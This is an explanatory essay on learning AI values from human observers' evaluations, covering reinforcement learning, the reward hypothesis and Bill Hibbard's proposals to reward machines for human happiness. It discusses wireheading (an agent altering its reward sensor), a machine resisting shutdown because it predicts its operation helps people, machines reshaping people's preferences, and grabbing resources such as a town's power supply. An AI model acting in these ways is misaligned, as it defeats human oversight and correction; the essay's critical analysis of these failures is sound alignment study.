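# Learning AI values from the evaluations of human observers

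## Reinforcement learning and the place of values in it

Learning from the evaluations of observers is one proposed way to give an artificial intelligence (AI) good values. People watch and judge what the system does, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more likely, in the hope that the system's values will come to follow theirs. An *observer* is anyone whose evaluation of the system's behaviour is used as reward. Starting in 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed this method for superintelligent machines (machines far more capable than any human), which would be rewarded for human happiness. Developers now use a later, related method to train the language models behind chatbots.

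The idea relies on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system tries something, receives a number as its reward, and learns through further attempts which actions bring higher numbers. Nobody supplies the correct action, whereas in the more familiar supervised learning each training example includes the correct answer. Reinforcement learning therefore suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can explain how to produce one. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a room is tidy, but very few people could write down the joint movements a robot arm needs to tidy it.

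### The loop

Researchers call the learner the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a single number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, together with a new observation $S_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again:

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

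(In the simplest version the agent observes the whole state. A real robot gets only what its sensors pick up.)

In reinforcement learning, the agent consists only of what it can change at will. A robot's motors and cameras therefore count as part of the environment, even though they are part of the robot, and so does whatever device computes the reward. Placing the reward outside the agent makes sense in theory because the reward defines the task, but this is a modelling convention that nothing physical enforces.

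The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. Formally it is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and learning means changing that function. One of the oldest reinforcement rules shows how little machinery this takes. Suppose that a household robot, on finding a toy, puts it in the toy box with probability $p$. Each time reward follows, the rule moves $p$ a fixed fraction of the way towards 1:

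$$p_{\text{new}} = \theta p + (1 - \theta), \qquad 0 < \theta < 1.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$ and a starting probability of 0.5, one reward lifts $p$ to 0.55 and ten rewards lift it to about 0.83. Modern *policy gradient* methods adjust the many parameters of a neural network instead of one probability, but they also make actions more probable when high reward follows them. The rule does not include the reason for the reward. It can only strengthen behaviour that has occurred, so an agent has to spend some time exploring actions whose results it does not yet know.

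### Reward over time

An agent that maximised only the next reward would be useless for most purposes, since good results often take many steps. The usual objective is the *discounted return*, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount rate* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent counts only the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. A $\gamma$ below 1 also keeps the infinite sum finite. For example, an endless stream of rewards of 1 adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

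The discount rate affects how the robot behaves. Suppose the robot can shove the toys under the sofa and collect a reward of 1 on the next step, or sort them into their boxes and collect a reward of 3 on the tenth. At $\gamma = 0.9$, sorting is worth $3 \times 0.9^9 \approx 1.16$, so the robot sorts. At $\gamma = 0.8$, sorting is worth about 0.40, so the robot shoves the toys under the sofa. The observer offers the same rewards in both cases, and the behaviour changes because an engineer sets a different discount rate.

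Delay brings a further difficulty, the *credit assignment problem*. When the owner comes home and praises the robot once for an afternoon of several thousand movements, the robot has to work out which of them earned the praise. Dividing the credit equally works when the movements contribute more or less independently, but it fails when they form a plan, because one early decision may have determined the outcome. Designers can reward intermediate steps instead, but a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. The more general remedy is to have the agent learn to predict its own future reward.

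### Two meanings of "value"

That prediction is what reinforcement learning theory calls *value*. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the return that the agent can expect if it starts from $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The doorway of a messy playroom can have a high value in this sense even though nobody ever praises the robot for standing in a doorway, because praise tends to follow once it goes in. Estimates of value ease the credit problem. After each step the agent nudges its estimate $V$ for the state it has just left towards what it has now learned:

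$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the bracket comes out positive, things have gone better than predicted, and the latest action can get credit at once without waiting for six o'clock.

In ordinary speech, and in the phrase "AI values", a value is something an agent cares about, such as honesty, other people's happiness or tidy rooms. In reinforcement learning, a "value function" is a forecast of future reward. A system can forecast its reward accurately even if it is rewarded for something its owner would detest. The plural "values" nearly always has the ordinary meaning.

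The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, examines exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. As summarised in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), their analysis treats a goal as a preference ordering over outcomes. A reward function captures the goal if ranking agents by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by preference. Under this definition, a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

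Four of the five axioms are the ones John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for expected utility in the 1940s. Any two outcomes must be comparable (completeness). Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome must not reverse the preference between them (independence). Preferences must not jump when probabilities change slightly (continuity). The fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call $\gamma$-Temporal Indifference, governs how delay may affect preferences.

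The axioms exclude some goals that people seem to have. Abel and colleagues point out that some philosophers think happiness and justice cannot be measured against each other. Anyone who agrees has preferences that violate completeness, so no single reward number can represent their goal. The independence axiom also rules out some common attitudes to risk.

### Reward and utility

Expected utility theory also supplies the other way of writing down what an agent is to aim for. A *utility function* scores outcomes, or whole histories of the world. The reward signal is the number that the agent receives after acting. The distinction sounds thin until one sees the two in a formula, and Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give both for the simplest case, an agent that acts once. Write $B(s \mid a)$ for the agent's probability that action $a$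 leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ for its probability of then receiving reward $r$. A reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest expected reward, and a utility maximiser picks the one with the highest expected utility:

$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

In the left-hand formula the state of the world matters only as a route to $r$. In the right-hand one $r$ does not occur.

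Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. As long as the sensor reports results accurately, both designs try to win. Now suppose the agent can also alter the sensor so that it always reads 1. If honest play wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest, its expected reward is 0.2, while altering the sensor has an expected reward of 1. A reinforcement learner therefore prefers to alter the sensor, a kind of shortcut known in the field as "wireheading", the term used in the paper's title. A utility maximiser gains nothing by doing so, because its utility still depends on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare the difference to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, a device offering perfectly pleasant delusions that a reinforcement learner would enter but a utility maximiser would not.

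The drawback of a utility function is that someone has to write it. This is easy for chess, but nobody knows how to do it for "make humans happy." The function must also take the agent's internal representation of the world as its input, and in a neural network that representation may be unreadable to the people who built it. Reward is much easier for them to provide, because they need only give more of it when they are more satisfied.

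### From the world to the learned goal

When the reward comes from a person's judgement, a chain of five links connects the world to whatever the trained system ends up wanting:

1. Something happens in the world after the system acts.
2. The observer perceives some of it.
3. The observer evaluates what they perceived.
4. A signal carries the evaluation to the learner as reward.
5. Training on many such rewards produces a system that pursues some goal.

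Everitt and Hutter's model formalizes the middle of this chain. A "principal" with true utility function $u^*$ observes the state $s$ and emits an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent doesn't see $\check{r}$ but receives $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ represents any change the state of the world makes to the signal. If the sensor is intact, $d_s$ leaves the signal unchanged; if the sensor is stuck at 1, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1. Because the model sets the inner reward equal to the true utility, it assumes perfect perception and evaluation, and every discrepancy arises in the fourth link. Human observers may err in either, so the chain needs separate second and third links.

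The first four links operate afresh for every reward, but the last depends on the whole history of training and on what the system was like beforehand. If training stops, the policy keeps producing actions without receiving any reward, and its goal shows in what it does in situations that training never covered. An agent that plans by explicitly predicting reward, like the one in the left-hand formula, pursues reward by design, but a policy that was only shaped by past rewards may pursue reward, tidy rooms, or something else that happened to accompany reward during training.

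*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has the same chain with one added part, a *reward model*. This is a function, learned from human judgements, that predicts how observers would evaluate a piece of behaviour. RLHF then trains a policy using rewards from this model in place of rewards from the observers.

In the household robot example, the owner looks round the living room at six each evening and says "well done" if she likes what she finds and "no" if she doesn't. A microphone and speech-recognition software turn these words into +1 and −1. On a good day the robot has put the toys in their box, the owner sees this and is rightly pleased, and the robot receives +1. After some months of good days, the robot keeps rooms tidy.

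One afternoon the owner's daughter tidies the room while the robot drives in circles. The owner comes in, sees a tidy floor and is pleased, and the microphone picks up her words correctly. Everything from perception onward has worked, but the robot's action did not make the room tidy, so the reward reinforces driving in circles.

On another day the toys are under the sofa, where she cannot see them. She wants a clear floor, so her judgement of what she can see is sound. In a different case she sees everything, including the drain cleaner that the robot has lined up neatly in a low cupboard her toddler can reach, and she approves because it looks orderly and she is tired. Here she perceives the scene correctly but evaluates it wrongly, and ten minutes' thought would have changed her mind.

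The signal can be wrong even when the observer makes no mistake. Suppose she finds a mess, and before she says anything, a quiz-show host on the television says "well done!" The software records +1. The robot's log then has the same entry for the quiz show, the sofa and the drain cleaner as for a properly tidied room, so the learning rule treats all four alike.

Suppose, finally, that none of this happens, and the owner would, on reflection, stand by every reward in six months of training. She lends the robot to her mother, who keeps a walking stick on the floor beside her armchair so that she can reach it. The robot puts the stick in a box. In the owner's living room, it would have received the same praise whether it followed the rule "keep the place as its occupant wants it" or "put whatever is on the floor into a box".

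## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness

If the household robot's reward had depended on how the people in the house felt, rather than on praise for a clear floor, it would have earned a low reward for putting the walking stick away. The owner's mother would have reached for the stick, found it gone, and shown her annoyance in her face and voice. Hibbard, who wrote software for visualising scientific data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted very powerful machines to get their values from this kind of reward. He set out the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a short magazine column that condensed a draft book. He kept revising it over the next five years, in papers and in arguments on mailing lists, so some objections apply only to certain versions.

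Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a century, and he worried about how many people they would know. A person can know roughly 200 others well. He thought machines that developed on Internet servers would know billions, and could follow in a single thought the social interactions that economists only estimate with statistics. In his 2002 paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he argued that the real threat was the power this knowledge would give them to manipulate society in ways people could never understand.

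Nobody could keep such a machine safe by inspecting its thoughts. Hibbard (2003) concluded that designers control only the machine's base values, from which it derives all its other values, and how accurately it models the world. He reached this conclusion in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list message about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a group that worked on safe AI.

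### Why learned values and not laws

The best-known alternative came from a 1942 story in which Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that breaks either of the others. Suppose the household robot's owner pours herself a third glass of wine. Asimov's wording doesn't settle whether the robot may stand by, because whether the glass counts as harm depends on her health, how her week has gone and her right to decide for herself.

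Someone has to judge such cases, and Hibbard thought neither machines nor people were suitable. If the machines judge, the laws are no longer a safeguard, because they mean whatever the machines take them to mean. If people judge, the cases will be too complex for them to handle. He compared the laws to expert systems, programs that try to reproduce a specialist's skill as a fixed list of rules, and held that the world is too complicated for any such list. He also argued that judgement is itself an intelligent behaviour, and that intelligent behaviours come from reinforcement according to some set of values. A machine able to apply the laws well would therefore already need good values, so designers should work on the values directly.

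This is a good argument against relying on a short list of laws alone. It is weaker against combining rules with learned values, which is roughly how human societies treat their members, and Hibbard doesn't really address that combination. In May 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at SIAI, challenged advocates of regulation to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard drafted one requiring any learning machine above a certain computing speed (he guessed $10^{15}$ operations per second) to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, with courts settling disputes. His rule binds the builders, and inspectors can apply it to a design before anyone switches the machine on, so it avoids part of his own objection. The inspectors would still have to decide whether a given program really recognises happiness, which looks about as hard as deciding what counts as harm.

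Rewarding machines for human happiness eases the problem of overwhelmed judges, because people no longer have to assess the machine's plans, only show how their own lives are going. Hibbard likened this to the way democracy relies on people to judge their own interests. Someone must still judge what to do when pleasing one person disappoints another. Hibbard expected the machine to learn how to balance such conflicts from its human teachers, who would therefore have to be sane people of good will. By 2003 he wanted them to be screened like people who control major weapons.

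### The 2001 design

Hibbard called the emotion he wanted to build in "love", meaning that the machine should want people to be happy and to prosper. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result of that learning into more intelligent machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. If $x_t$ is what the machine sees and hears of people at step $t$, and $h$ is the finished recogniser, then

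$$R_t = h(x_t),$$

and $h$ never changes again. The draft regulation adds that $h$ comes from supervised learning, with experts in human behaviour doing the training. A small group thus fixes once and for all which expressions count as happy, and everyone else supplies the expressions.

Unlike the owner's "well done", the feedback to Hibbard's machine comes from how people seem to feel, whatever the cause, and they need not know that the machine has done anything. They are observers in an unusual sense, because they evaluate their own situation, which includes the machine's actions. One advantage is that an action that hurts people in a way nobody thought to complain about can still lower the reward. But the credit assignment problem becomes enormous, because a sunny morning, a football result and a year of careful work on the water supply all affect the same reward.

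As a remedy, Hibbard proposed that machines learn to forecast human happiness, much as investors' learning programs already forecast the prices of securities, and use the forecasts as values too. He would also have included forecasts of health and wealth. The 2002 paper explains how forecasting helps when the benefits of an action are delayed. If a machine replaces a town's lead pipes, no one looks happier that week, and the benefit appears years later in healthier children. In a simulation of the town, however, the new pipes and the healthier children can be moments apart, so the machine can reinforce the decision there by ordinary means. A chess player does something similar when thinking through a lost game to find the bad move. Hibbard even suggested that consciousness evolved as a simulator of this kind.

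Hibbard also used the simulation model to answer the charge of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reward and punishment with little reference to inner thought. In a message headed *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Hibbard (2002) replied to Yudkowsky that reasoning and planning would emerge from reinforcement learning once it included a good enough model of the world.

When critics said that his machine would settle for giving people drugs, Hibbard again compared it to a baby. A baby, he wrote in 2003, loves its mother because of simple values such as touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and as its mind grows it connects these to a rich set of values about her. Hibbard expected a machine to start with smiles in the same way and learn to associate happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and addiction. Drugs might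 make people happy for a while, but an intelligent machine would learn that they don't in the long run. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Much of the argument depends on the analogy, which conflates two kinds of learning. A growing child learns what makes its mother smile, and it also comes to care about her for her own sake. A better simulation model supplies the first kind. In the 2001 design, $h$ stays as the experts left it, so a better model makes the machine better at finding whatever raises $h$. If freedom and friendship raise it most reliably, the machine will promote them, but if something easier works, the machine will use its model to find that too. Yudkowsky's example of something easier was a galaxy filled with tiny smiling faces, and he and Hibbard argued about it for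 years.

### Two layers of learning

Hibbard changed the design in 2004 in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a three-page symposium paper that describes a brain as a set of learning processes that feed into one another. Each process has its own inputs, internal representation, outputs and reinforcement value, and what one process learns can be used in another's reward. Some processes learn the simulation model and are rewarded for accurate prediction. For safety, Hibbard proposed two more sets of processes, which make up the *two-layer design*. He gives each set only one sentence, so the inputs below come from his general account of how such processes work.

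| Layer | What goes in | What reinforces it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Sights and sounds of people, and their responses to the machine's readings | Agreement from the humans it currently recognises | Who is human, and how happy or unhappy they are |
| Behaviour | Sensory information and forecasts from the simulation model | Human happiness, by the recognition layer's current criteria | Actions in the world |

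Suppose the household robot reads the owner's tight smile as happiness. She tells it that she is exhausted and was being polite. The recognition layer scores badly and adjusts, so that the next tight smile reads as mild unhappiness. The behaviour layer has been collecting reward for whatever produces tight smiles, such as vacuuming during her phone calls, and now it stops collecting it. In symbols the change from 2001 is a single subscript:

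$$R_t = h_t(x_t)$$

The happiness recogniser now has a date attached, and people's answers continue to change it. In the earlier design, later objections could not change what counted as happy.

Hibbard gave up static recognition because he expected people to change, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. In 2005 he mentioned biological modification and prosthetics. A recogniser trained on faces from 2001 might be useless for people who no longer had such faces. By 2006 he repudiated the hard-wired version, though he didn't claim that it must end badly. Hibbard (2006) suggests in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to Yudkowsky, that a superintelligent machine might notice that people would be happier if they could take other physical forms and still count as human, and might then modify itself to allow this. Designers might as well build in continued learning from the start.

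The case for relearning is stronger than Hibbard made it. A machine with a frozen recogniser treats a future full of people whose happiness it can't recognise as a future without happy people, which gives it a reason to keep everyone in a form it can recognise.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the same exchange, saw "no relevant difference" between the two designs. Hibbard replied that a fair critic should attack the strongest version, in which the machine recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any person could and keeps relearning as they change. It also models what makes each individual happy in the long run and how people affect one another's happiness. His other three conditions concern how to combine the happiness of many people. That is a fair demand, but his first condition assumes something that the design has to achieve. Much of their disagreement was about whether agreement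 from humans would produce accurate recognition.

Hibbard also favored continued correction when he objected to Yudkowsky's own proposal, which was to have a powerful program work out what humanity would collectively want and then give a superintelligence the result as its goal. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) preferred a continuing interaction between the machine and humanity, since he saw no reason to think that history has a final state to compute. He granted that intelligent machines would design their successors, whose values might drift, and he offered no guarantee against this. He hoped that people would stay "in the loop" and go on reinforcing what served their interests.

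### Who gets to agree

The recognition layer learns from "agreement from the currently recognized set of humans", in Hibbard's words. This is circular. The machine has to know who the humans are before it can consult them, and one of the things on which it consults them is who the humans are. Write $H_t$ for the set of beings that the recogniser $h_t$ accepts as human. Each round then runs

$$h_t \;\rightarrow\; H_t \;\rightarrow\; \text{agreement within } H_t \;\rightarrow\; h_{t+1} \;\rightarrow\; H_{t+1}.$$

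Circles like this can work. Electorates decide, through the parliaments they choose, who else may vote. Men alone elected the British parliament that gave women the vote in 1918, as well as the earlier ones that refused. The outcome depends heavily on who is included at the start and whether they speak for those who are excluded.

The first set might leave some people out. Parkinson's disease can make a face stiff and inexpressive, so a recogniser that learned from lively faces might fail to count some patients as people. Their protests then don't count, because they are outside $H_t$. Their relatives are inside it, though, and if the machine asks about the missing patients and the relatives answer, the next set includes them. A group with no friends inside the set can't be added this way.

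It is worse if the set includes things that aren't human. Suppose $H_t$ contains 100 people and 150 talking machines that pass for people, and agreement means a majority. The machines then decide every question, even if all 100 people object. If they accept more talking machines as human, the error grows with each round. The behaviour layer also earns reward for making talking machines look happy, which is probably much easier than making people happy.

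Hibbard doesn't say where the first set comes from. Supervised learning is the obvious candidate, in which case the 2001 recogniser would be the starting point for the method that replaces it. He also doesn't define "agreement", which determines whether the exhausted owner can correct the robot by herself. She can if each person has the last word on her own feelings, but under majority rule her family can outvote her, and the robot will keep classifying her as happy.

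The two layers also don't stay separate in practice. The behaviour layer acts on the same people whose agreement trains the recognition layer, so making them agree more readily can also change its own future reward. Hibbard presents the layering as a way to keep up with changes in humanity, but he describes nothing that would prevent the machine from causing those changes.

### Satisfaction over the long term

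A year later, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) gave a fuller account of what the machine should recognise. He considered a complex formula for human well-being but rejected it because letting people express their own well-being better respects their freedom. He wanted the machine to recognise expressions of long-term satisfaction with life rather than immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", that people who chase pleasure fail to find happiness while people with a purpose beyond their own pleasure find it. In reinforcement learning terms, Hibbard thought that people who chase pleasure give too much weight to immediate rewards and have a poor model of what will make them happy later. He therefore wanted the machine to have a good model and a discount rate that gives heavy weight to the distant future.

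The discount rate decided whether the household robot hid the toys or sorted them, and it can decide between pleasure and satisfaction in the same way. Act A, say a drug, gives a person $+10$ now and $-1$ at each of the next 20 steps. Act B, say help with enrolling in a course she will come to enjoy, gives her nothing now and $+1$ at each of the next 20 steps. Their discounted values are

$$V_A = 10 - \sum_{k=1}^{20}\gamma^k, \qquad V_B = \sum_{k=1}^{20}\gamma^k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{20}\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{20})}{1-\gamma}.$$

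At $\gamma = 0.5$ the sum is almost exactly 1, so A is worth about 9 and B about 1, and the machine hands over the drug. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is about 18, so A is worth about $-8$ and B about 18, and the machine helps with the course. The machine's choice changes from A to B where the sum equals 5, at a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.84.

So a high discount factor $\gamma$ does fix the fault Hibbard had in mind, a machine that panders to people today and leaves them worse off later. The $\gamma$ needed depends on the length of a step. If a step is one day, even at $\gamma = 0.99$ a happy day a year from now counts for about 2.5 per cent of a happy day today. Making it count for half would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.998.

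But the twenty later numbers are forecasts, and a higher $\gamma$ gives them more weight in the machine's choice. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that the drug will leave the person mildly content, at $+1$ a step instead of $-1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this mistake raises the value of A by 2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it raises the value by 36, from $-8$ to 28, and the machine prefers the drug to the course. A lower $\gamma$ limits the effect of such mistakes but also makes the machine neglect the future. Hibbard saw that he needed both the right discount rate and an accurate model, and he trusted superior intelligence to supply the model.

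Even a perfect model doesn't cover every case, because the $-1$ at each later step is a reading by the recognition layer. If the drug leaves people smiling and saying that all is well while they lose their jobs and friends, the readings may be $+1$ instead, and the machine will have forecast them correctly. No discount rate can fix this, because the readings measure people's moods rather than whether they are satisfied with their lives.

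### No interests of its own

By 2004, Hibbard held that human happiness should be the only value that reinforces a machine's behaviour in the world. He thought any value in the machine's own interest very dangerous, because people who cannot follow its thoughts cannot resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs. In the 2001 column he had worried even about machines that want human company, since people sometimes want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding a machine when people want to be with *it*, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them, but this is an odd safeguard for a machine skilled at social manipulation.

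Hibbard accepted that such machines would still develop some self-interest indirectly. For example, a machine rewarded for human happiness has a reason to improve its own predictions, since better predictions help it make people happy. In the 2002 paper he called such derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human ones. That follows only if the machine represents human interests correctly. If it predicts that its continued operation will bring people great long-term happiness, it has a reason to resist being switched off for their benefit, even when they want to switch it off. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) devotes a chapter to unintended actions of this kind, and also moves from rewards to utility functions computed from the agent's model of the world.

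Another problem is that the processes that learn the simulation model are rewarded for accuracy, and greater accuracy takes more computing power, which uses electricity, land and materials that people need. In 2005 Hibbard therefore added a rule that the machine may increase its computing resources only when its model predicts that the gain in accuracy will produce a net increase in human happiness. For example, it could take over a town's power supply only if it predicted that better forecasts would benefit people more than the blackout would harm them.

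The limit does not cap growth, and the machine applies it to itself, using the same model whose shortcomings are the reason for growing. Giving more weight to long-term happiness also works against the limit. Suppose an expansion reduces people's happiness by 10 units now and raises it by a fixed amount at every later step, forever. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the gain must exceed 10 units per step to outweigh the initial loss, whereas at $\gamma = 0.99$ a little over 0.1 is enough.

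## Whose evaluations count, and what they measure

Under Hibbard's rule, a machine may grow only if growth brings a net increase in human happiness. Applying the rule requires a number for each person's happiness and a way to combine the numbers, and Hibbard changed his mind about both. These choices matter even for a machine that learns without error, because it will pursue whatever its observers' evaluations measure, on behalf of whichever observers it counts.

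### Four things an evaluation can measure

An observer can report how she feels now, how satisfied she is with her life, whether she approves of what the machine did, or (with more difficulty) what she would want if she knew more. If the machine repaired her boiler, all four evaluations are favorable, but in other cases the four evaluations differ.

Momentary pleasure is the simplest target. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes models that learn to score a written scenario by how pleasant it is for the person in it, using pairs of scenarios that workers had ranked. Suppose the household robot starts another episode of a television series whenever one ends. Its owner enjoys every episode, but by December she thinks she has wasted the autumn and blames the robot. If anyone had shown her in September how much she would watch, she would have asked it to stop.

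Life satisfaction, which Hibbard chose in 2005, would reflect the wasted autumn, but it can rest on a false belief. For example, a retired headteacher whose hip hurts all day might find most of her hours unpleasant but still be highly satisfied with her life because she thinks her old school is thriving. The school has in fact closed, and her robot hides the letters about it. If asked, she would say that a robot may not hide her post, and she would want to know about the school.

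Approval of the machine's conduct fails in a different way. A man with a cold asks for antibiotics, and he approves when the machine supplies them promptly and politely. But the pills do nothing against a virus and upset his stomach, so his life is no better, and he wouldn't have asked for them if he had understood that.

To illustrate the last target, suppose a woman gives money each month to a fraudulent charity. She loves the thank-you letters, and giving is part of why she is content with her life. If the machine stops the payments and can't convince her of the reason, it scores worse on the first three measures, even though it has done what she would want if she knew where the money went.

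Informed wants are therefore an attractive target, but we can't ask a better-informed version of a person what they want. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, discuss a machine that would extrapolate people's values and act on the result. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, asked what algorithm would do this extrapolation and had no answer himself. Hibbard's 2014 book offers a partial substitute, in which the machine builds a model of each person, lets the model explore a possible future by sight and sound, and has it score that future between 0 and 1. The donor's model would lower its score because of the fraud only if the charity's accounts were part of what it explored. Hibbard also admits that seeing a future is less accurate than living in it.

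One test of such candidates, from Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, is whether a life that scored highly on the proposed measure would be good for the person living it. Butlin applies it to a fifth candidate, a person's innate reward function, the inborn tendency to treat food and company as good and injury as bad. If the social rewards require real friendships, and if progress in learning is itself rewarding, a high-reward life contains friends, knowledge and skill as well as food. But if the brain generates its own reward signal, direct brain stimulation might score just as well. The brain may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, in which case there is no single function to aim at.

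Butlin's test requires some independent idea of a good life, and the reason for learning values was that nobody could write one down. But people can often recognise a bad life without being able to define a good one, so they can use the test to reject targets even if they can't use it to confirm that a target is good.

### Preferences and what lies beneath them

Much of the technical work avoids choosing among these targets by talking about preferences, which it infers from people's choices. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment that shows the problem with this. A child points to either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, then receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point to the five, although they understand the rule. A machine that inferred preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

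A better model of human error would handle the treats, but it needs some assumption about which behaviour is error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a learner that favours simple explanations can't rule out from behaviour alone that a person is systematically acting against her own preferences.

Sotala also objects that a bare preference leaves out its reasons. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes then made every flight a potential trespass, so Congress and the Supreme Court limited the right. They could do so sensibly because they had some idea of what landowners needed the right for. A machine that had learned only that landowners prefer unlimited height would have had no basis for deciding how to limit it.

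His alternative joins the two meanings of "value", the forecast of future reward and the thing a person cares about. The brain forms concepts that group situations which tend to lead to reward, and these concepts acquire a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that encodes at least part of the forecast. On this account, human values are those concepts that people have come to care about for their own sake. For example, a person might at first value friendship because it leads to warmth and food, and later value it even when it brings neither.

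A machine built on this definition would learn what rewards a person, map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes and judge its own planned actions. If a plan to rewrite her brain would violate her values, the machine must drop it, however happy the rewritten brain would be. Approval of the machine's conduct is therefore a check on what it does and doesn't have to be its goal.

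Sotala acknowledges that his account makes no new testable predictions yet and doesn't fully explain why an addict acts against his wish to quit. It gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, which he calls a conjecture. He also notes that the values a person ends up with may depend on the order in which she works through her moral conflicts. He would let the machine nudge her towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided her present values endorse the nudging. That condition is important because the machine would be helping to choose the values it then has to serve.

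Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject preferences as the target for any broadly useful system. People construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as loyalty or cruelty, and they may have no settled preference between two goods that they have never traded off. If a woman turns down a job out of loyalty to her firm, a record that she declined doesn't help anyone predict what she will do when the firm changes hands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against each other, but they argue that a general assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects.

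This approach handles the case of the man with the antibiotics better, since a good pharmacist would have refused him. It also stays close to learning from observers, because people still answer "Did it act as a good assistant should?" by evaluating conduct, and training could turn their answers into reward. The difference is that the observer judges by a public standard instead of her own wishes, so the difficulty becomes agreeing on that standard.

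### Values that shift and clash

Hibbard knew most of these difficulties. In the 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser he listed three. A person's preferences often violate the laws of probability, so no utility function can express them. They change with experience ("propaganda works", he remarked). And different people's preferences conflict, so a machine that serves more than one person has to combine them. The second obstacle is why he wanted machines to keep relearning. In the 2014 book he asked whether anyone today would want the world run on the prejudices of past centuries. (A machine that can change people's preferences may also change them to suit itself, which is a separate danger.)

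Hibbard thought group hatred was the hardest problem. Some people want other groups subjugated or dead, and a machine that learned everyone's values accurately would learn that too. He suggested "semantic surgery", which would remove such wishes from the values that go into the utility function without interfering with the people who hold them. He didn't say who would decide what to remove. The decision can't simply come from the observers' evaluations, since those are what the surgery is meant to correct.

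Hibbard still thought the imperfections were tolerable, because every reasonable person regards human extinction as almost the worst possible outcome, and any decent way of combining values would preserve that judgement. Muehlhauser replied that some people believe in fates worse than death, and that the philosopher David Benatar argues it is better never to exist. Hibbard answered that Benatar's book does not express human values accurately, since natural selection gave people the ambition to survive and reproduce. Muehlhauser then asked whether "human values" meant only the drives that evolution supplied. The question was fair, because Hibbard had again set aside views that people actually hold, using a standard he hadn't learned from them. His argument does give reason to think that a competent attempt to combine values is unlikely to result in extinction, but it applies much less to the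 other futures on Muehlhauser's list, such as one where everybody survives in a zoo.

### Adding people up

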